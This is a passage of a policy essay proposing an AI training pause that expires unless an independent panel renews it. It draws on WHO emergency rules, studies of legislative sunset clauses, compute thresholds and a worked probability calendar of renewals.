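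A pause that covered every leading developer would weaken that motive, since a company that reported a danger would not fall behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that employees who signed the July statement acknowledged that no company can realistically slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down alone, which is some evidence against this. But their completed pauses lasted weeks, and both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to look careful.

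Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-week pause by all the American companies would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Four consecutive pauses could exhaust a six-month lead, and eight or nine could exhaust a twelve-month lead. A single American company pausing alone could do so for much less time before losing its lead, because its nearest rival may be only weeks behind.

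The IHR bind nearly every state, and WHO's advice during the West African Ebola epidemic was still worth giving even though nearly a third of states exceeded or disregarded it. Only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, can train the most advanced AI models, so a pause would need the agreement of far fewer parties, and inspectors would have fewer places to watch. But if one leading developer refused, the others would have a strong reason to resume.

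The United States and China can also block an agreement, whereas no state can block a PHEIC. In March 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, Wilkinson and colleagues argued that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. By late July Altman was telling reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development. Even if American companies have changed their minds, China's objection remains, because it concerns secrecy and would apply to almost any inspection of a training run.

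A successful AI training pause would also give its reviewers little new evidence about the danger, because nobody learns what the next model could do while training is stopped. The Ebola committee, by contrast, has new case counts when it meets every three months, because the epidemic has continued. OpenAI dealt with this lack of evidence in August by continuing smaller runs to test its safeguards while the largest one waited. Reviewers of an AI pause would mostly be judging whether the safeguards were ready.

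## Designing an AI training pause that expires unless renewed

None of the AI halts of 2026 had both a fixed end date and a body outside the company that could extend it. A pause on the sunset-and-renew model would have both, ending on a set date unless outside reviewers renewed it. The date is useful only if it makes someone look at the evidence again, and legislatures have been testing whether expiry dates do this for much longer than WHO has.

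### Do expiry dates bring real review?

Lawmakers often add expiry dates, known as sunset clauses, to anti-terrorism laws, with poor results. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) cites an international study by John Finn, who found that such laws very rarely expire. Sixteen sections of the US Patriot Act were due to lapse at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed the Act several times after little evaluation. In Britain, only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing the 2005 law on control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects who had not been convicted. A committee later spent 32 minutes on a five-year renewal of the law that replaced it.

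The American sunset movement of the late 1970s, which hoped to shrink the federal government, did no better. Lawmakers "simply rubber-stamped" most of its laws when they came up for extension, according to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a thesis in law and economics.

Israel is a partial exception. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary Israeli laws he studied did expire, but he found only a weak link between temporary laws and better regulation. An expiry date can remove a law without anyone evaluating it. If a training pause ended that way, a dangerous model could be released.

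Survey experiments suggest why renewal becomes a habit. In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) asked Jewish Israelis whether to allow physical interrogation in terrorism cases. People were more willing to approve the policy if it was already in force than if it was new, although the researchers told them nothing about whether it had worked. These were members of the public judging the treatment of suspects, so expert reviewers of a training pause might behave differently, but WHO's polio committee suggests that experts can also favor measures already in force.

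There is some evidence that better design helps. Jones and Quandt compared US states from 1963 to 2022 and concluded, according to Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, that expiry dates work best when lawmakers might let a law lapse and must actively choose to renew it. That is plausible, but the study is weak support for it. Cicero Institute's *New Research* reports that sunset reviews of state agencies were associated with a 27 to 60 per cent rise in economic output per person. A review procedure is very unlikely to have caused so large a rise, so the comparison probably picked up other differences between the states.

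Even poor reviews may be better than none. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) argues that expiry dates would have eased many of the problems with the open-ended authorisations for war that Congress passed in 2001 and 2002.

Molloy and colleagues conclude that the duty to review matters more than the expiry date. The Canadian and British anti-terrorism laws they examined required both houses to vote on renewal, but did not require anyone to assess whether the powers had worked. An AI training pause needs rules on who reviews it and what information they must see.

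### Who makes the finding and whom they consult

Under the IHR, one official decides whether an event is an emergency, and experts advise. For AI, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that would give the power to pause to a network of safety institutes. Wilkinson and colleagues also favour the institutes, because some already have agreements with leading developers that give them access other bodies lack.

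Copying the WHO's reliance on a single official would be a mistake, because the United States and China are unlikely to trust the same person, and one person is easier to pressure than a group. But a network that had to agree before acting would be slow. One compromise is to let any of a few designated institutes order the first term of a pause alone, and to require a majority of an independent panel for every renewal. A false alarm would then normally pause training for only one term.

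The panel should not include developers' employees, but the developer should be able to present its case, as an affected state can under the IHR. The panel members' names and votes should be public from the start, to avoid the suspicion that WHO's secrecy caused in 2009.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend trigger conditions that would start emergency powers automatically. Bank regulators already do something similar. They score the largest banks, and a score above a threshold automatically brings stricter supervision. AI tests are not yet reliable enough for this. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the wording of a test question can significantly alter a model's result. A bad result should therefore not impose a pause automatically, but should require an institute to decide within days whether to impose one.

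If a pause agreement adopted the IHR's 48-hour consultation, the host state would be the country where the developer trains its models. The short deadline would prevent the host from delaying, but it would matter less than in an outbreak, because the host would have to enforce the pause and could decline to if it still disagreed after 48 hours.

Two days is also long enough for a company to finish a run or copy a model elsewhere, so the company should have to stop training as soon as the institute notifies it, before the consultation starts. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they can resume after two days with little loss. The first term should start on the day training stops.

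### Whether the finding expires, and how long a term lasts

Under the IHR, temporary recommendations expire on a set date but the emergency declaration does not. This makes some sense, since a danger does not end on a fixed date. But an open-ended finding that a company's model is dangerous could scare off its customers and investors for years without anyone having to review it.

It would be better for the finding to expire with the pause. The developer's duties to report incidents and protect the model from theft could continue for a fixed period afterward, such as six months. The institute's evidence would stay public.

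The length of a term should reflect how long it takes to test a model and fix its safeguards. The companies' completed pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, so three months should be enough for serious testing and fixes. A shorter term would limit the harm from a false alarm, but it would require more renewals, and each one could fail through accident or delay.

To avoid gaps like WHO's, a pause panel should meet at least three weeks before each expiry date. It should also be able to grant one extension of about a week if its decision is not ready.

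The opposite problem is a sudden restart after a failed renewal vote. Under Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020, MPs voted every six months on whether to continue its temporary powers. If they voted no, ministers had up to 21 days to end them. A pause could include a similar interval, which would give inspectors time to check the safeguards before training resumed.

### What a renewal has to prove

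The IHR set no specific standard of evidence for renewing temporary recommendations, but a training pause needs one. While training is stopped, reviewers should assess the paused model's test results, the safeguards the developer has completed, and the work that remains.

Article 5 of the IHR offers a better model. WHO's text gives states five years to build the required capacity to detect and report outbreaks. A state can get two more years if it shows a justified need and has a plan. A second extension, of at most two years, requires exceptional circumstances and a new plan, and no third is allowed. A pause could work the same way, with every renewal after the first requiring an explanation of why the previous plan fell short.

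Deciding who has to prove what is harder, and Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about it. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes policymakers will have to prove a model is dangerous, and wants tests that would convince them, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe.

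Expiry favours Righetti's approach, because the pause ends if nobody proves anything. This matters most when test results are ambiguous, and Righetti explains why they often will be. A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it could answer biology questions correctly without being able to help a novice build a weapon.

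The default could instead depend on who has failed to act. If the developer hands over everything the panel asked for and the panel does not decide in time, the pause ends. If the developer withholds evidence, the pause continues until it complies. The panel would have to fix its list of requests at the start of each term. Otherwise, it could prolong a pause indefinitely by asking for more evidence.

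Strong evidence of danger could also renew the pause automatically. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, discuss laws that expire unless an evaluation shows that they work. They distinguish between a good result that renews the law automatically and one that only allows lawmakers to renew it. Automatic renewal would protect a pause from lobbying, but it would rely too much on immature tests. For now, the evidence should permit a renewal without requiring one.

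### An outer limit, and the rules that follow it

WHO kept its polio and COVID-19 advice in place past the outer limit by renewing it repeatedly. A pause treaty should prevent this by applying the limit to the training run rather than to each pause order. For example, it could limit pauses of the same run, or a substantially similar one, to a total of 18 months in any three years. A new finding would restart the count only if it concerned a danger the panel had not already considered, and a court or arbitrator would decide whether it did.

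People would argue over what counts as "substantially similar." A panel might describe an old danger as new, and a developer might make small changes to a paused run and call it a different one. But a court can settle such arguments case by case.

The limit on a pause should be set in months. Suppose the treaty instead ended a pause at the second yearly conference after it was ordered, as the IHR do with Assemblies. If the conference opened each September, a pause ordered in August could last 13 months and one ordered in October could last 23. Molloy and colleagues criticise a similar rule in Canada's 2001 Anti-Terrorism Act. Some powers under the Act ended on the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after a certain date, and few outsiders could have worked out when that would be.

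The main argument against any outer limit is that the model may still be dangerous when the limit takes effect. The limit ends only the panel's temporary power, and governments could replace it with lasting rules. If they failed to agree, however, the run would restart. Restarting is acceptable if a mistake would be harmful but correctable. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's fear of a single fatal mistake should reject both the outer limit and automatic expiry.

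Lasting rules take time, so governments should start on them earlier than WHO did with its standing advice. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend ready-made treaties that settle the scope and main obligations in advance and leave details, such as which sectors to cover, to be adapted to the crisis. They cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in cooling, which governments could adopt fairly quickly because a US-led draft had existed for years.

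A permanent rule drafted in advance could also make it too easy to turn a temporary pause into a permanent one. To guard against that, a conference of governments should vote on the permanent rule separately, and the panel that renewed the pause should only supply evidence.

### Binding force and checks

Companies would have even more reason than governments to ignore advice, so a pause has to be binding. The simplest method would be a treaty in which the few states that host leading developers promise to turn a finding into a domestic order. Companies should be able to challenge the order in court, but training should stay paused while the court decides.

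A binding treaty would attract fewer states, which matters little as long as the United States and China both join.

Inspectors also need something to measure, and most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review use the amount of computing in a training run. They do so because few companies make the chips and computing is easier to detect and count than a model's abilities. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A low threshold would cover many harmless projects, while a high one could miss dangerous models.

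Any threshold also goes out of date, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. Miotti and Wasil propose reviewing it at least once a year, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler as often as every couple of months. With three-month terms, the panel could update the threshold at each renewal. Without updates, developers might be able to legally train models a year later that are as capable as those the pause blocked in its first month.

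### An invented case on a calendar

Suppose a safety institute flags a training run on 1 March 2027 and the company stops it the same day. Each term of the pause lasts three months. Governments hold a conference that opens every 1 September, and the pause can last at most until the second conference, 18 months after the flag. Reaching that limit would take six terms, and so five renewals.

Suppose that reviewers renew a justified pause with probability 0.9 and an unjustified one, out of habit, with probability 0.95. These numbers are assumptions, though Emergency Committee reviews have continued emergencies at a similar rate, 92 per cent. If the votes are independent, the justified pause has a 0.9⁵, or 0.59, chance of being renewed all five times, while the unjustified one has a 0.95⁵, or 0.77, chance.

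| Date | Event | Chance a justified pause is still in force | Chance an unjustified pause is still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Run stopped | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 June 2027 | First renewal | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 September 2027 | Second renewal; first conference | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 1 December 2027 | Third renewal | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 1 March 2028 | Fourth renewal | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 1 June 2028 | Fifth renewal | 0.59 | 0.77 |
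| 1 September 2028 | Outer limit; second conference | Ends | Ends |

Reviews like these would do harm, because they would end 41 per cent of justified pauses early but only 23 per cent of unjustified ones. Reviewers who can tell the two apart would instead end a larger share of the unjustified pauses. Suppose careful reviewers renew a justified pause with probability 0.98 and an unjustified one with probability 0.6. The next table compares both kinds of reviewer for three term lengths, again over 18 months.

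| Length of term | Renewals | Habit: justified | Habit: unjustified | Careful: justified | Careful: unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 12 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.78 | Under 0.01 |
| Three months | 5 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Six months | 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

Under habitual reviewers, a justified pause has a 0.81 chance of surviving with six-month terms, compared with 0.59 with three-month terms. But with six-month terms every unjustified pause lasts at least six months, and even careful reviewers would let more than a third of them run to the limit. Frequent reviews are useful only if the reviewers are good. The table's figures also depend on a six-month renewal being as easy to win as a three-month one, which is doubtful.

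The assumption that votes are independent is even weaker, because the same people would usually be judging much the same evidence each time. If the panel finds the evidence convincing in nine out of ten justified cases and never changes its mind, a justified pause has a 0.9 chance of passing all five votes, the same as its chance of passing the first.

The polio committee continued its emergency at 44 reviews in a row. Outside polio, committees continued emergencies at 85 per cent of reviews. If each polio review had independently had the same chance of continuation, the chance of 44 in a row would have been less than one in a thousand.

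The chance of renewal can also change over time. If each renewal makes the next easier, as the findings of Motsenok and colleagues suggest, the probability might rise from 0.90 to 0.98 in steps of 0.02, and the justified pause would survive with probability 0.73. If costs and impatience grow instead, it might fall from 0.90 to 0.70 in steps of 0.05, and the pause would survive with probability 0.32. The baseline figure of 0.59 assumes that the chance of renewal stays at 0.90.

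The calendar is also flawed because the last term ends on the day the second conference opens, before governments can vote on lasting rules. The first conference should therefore receive a draft of those rules, which leaves a year for negotiation, and the pause's outer limit should fall a few weeks after the second conference closes.

### Rivals, waiting and lobbying

The most serious objection is that rivals would keep training during the pause. A company that stopped alone for 18 months would lose its lead, and the most advanced models would come from developers who had refused to pause. A pause that covered every developer above the computing threshold would avoid this. If a member state had evidence that another was training in secret, it could also demand an immediate review, which would reassure governments that they could leave a broken agreement.

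If an important rival refuses to pause from the start, I see no good way to defend a long pause. A single term could still make sense, for example to fix a known security flaw, but renewing it five times would not. This is the main reason to prefer an agreement between states to one-off orders against single companies.

Another objection is that companies would simply wait for the pause to expire. They could keep buying chips and improving their methods, then train a much larger model the day it ended, so the pause would delay the danger but make the next jump bigger. If a company's computing power doubled every year, it would have 2.8 times as much after 18 months.

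If the pause continues while a developer withholds evidence, the developer gains nothing by stalling. The first run afterwards could also be no larger than the one the pause stopped, with tests before each further increase. Companies could still develop better methods during the pause, so this only partly answers the objection.

Expiry dates also attract lobbyists. Underhill and Ayres cite research on lawmakers who extract concessions from groups that fear losing an expiring law, and a survey in which twelve US states had abandoned their sunset reviews, partly because of cost and intensive lobbying. A training pause would be especially vulnerable because a company could end it by winning a single renewal vote. If lobbying cut a justified pause's chance at each renewal from 0.9 to 0.8, its chance of surviving five renewals would fall from 0.59 to 0.33.

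Open-ended rules attract lobbying too, though it is harder to see without an expiry date to watch. Six-month terms would reduce the votes to two and raise that 0.33 to 0.64. The scheme could also require panel members to publish their contacts with developers and bar them from working for a developer for some years after they leave the panel.

Supporters might accept these risks in the hope that an expiry date would win over opponents of a pause. The evidence for that is mixed. Underhill and Ayres describe a study by Fagan and Bilgel of 1,025 bills in the US Congress, which found that 13 per cent of those with time limits passed, against 5 per cent of permanent ones. But lawmakers may attach time limits to bills that were already more likely to pass. When Underhill and Ayres randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read proposed laws with or without an expiry date, the date did not raise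 overall support. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones.
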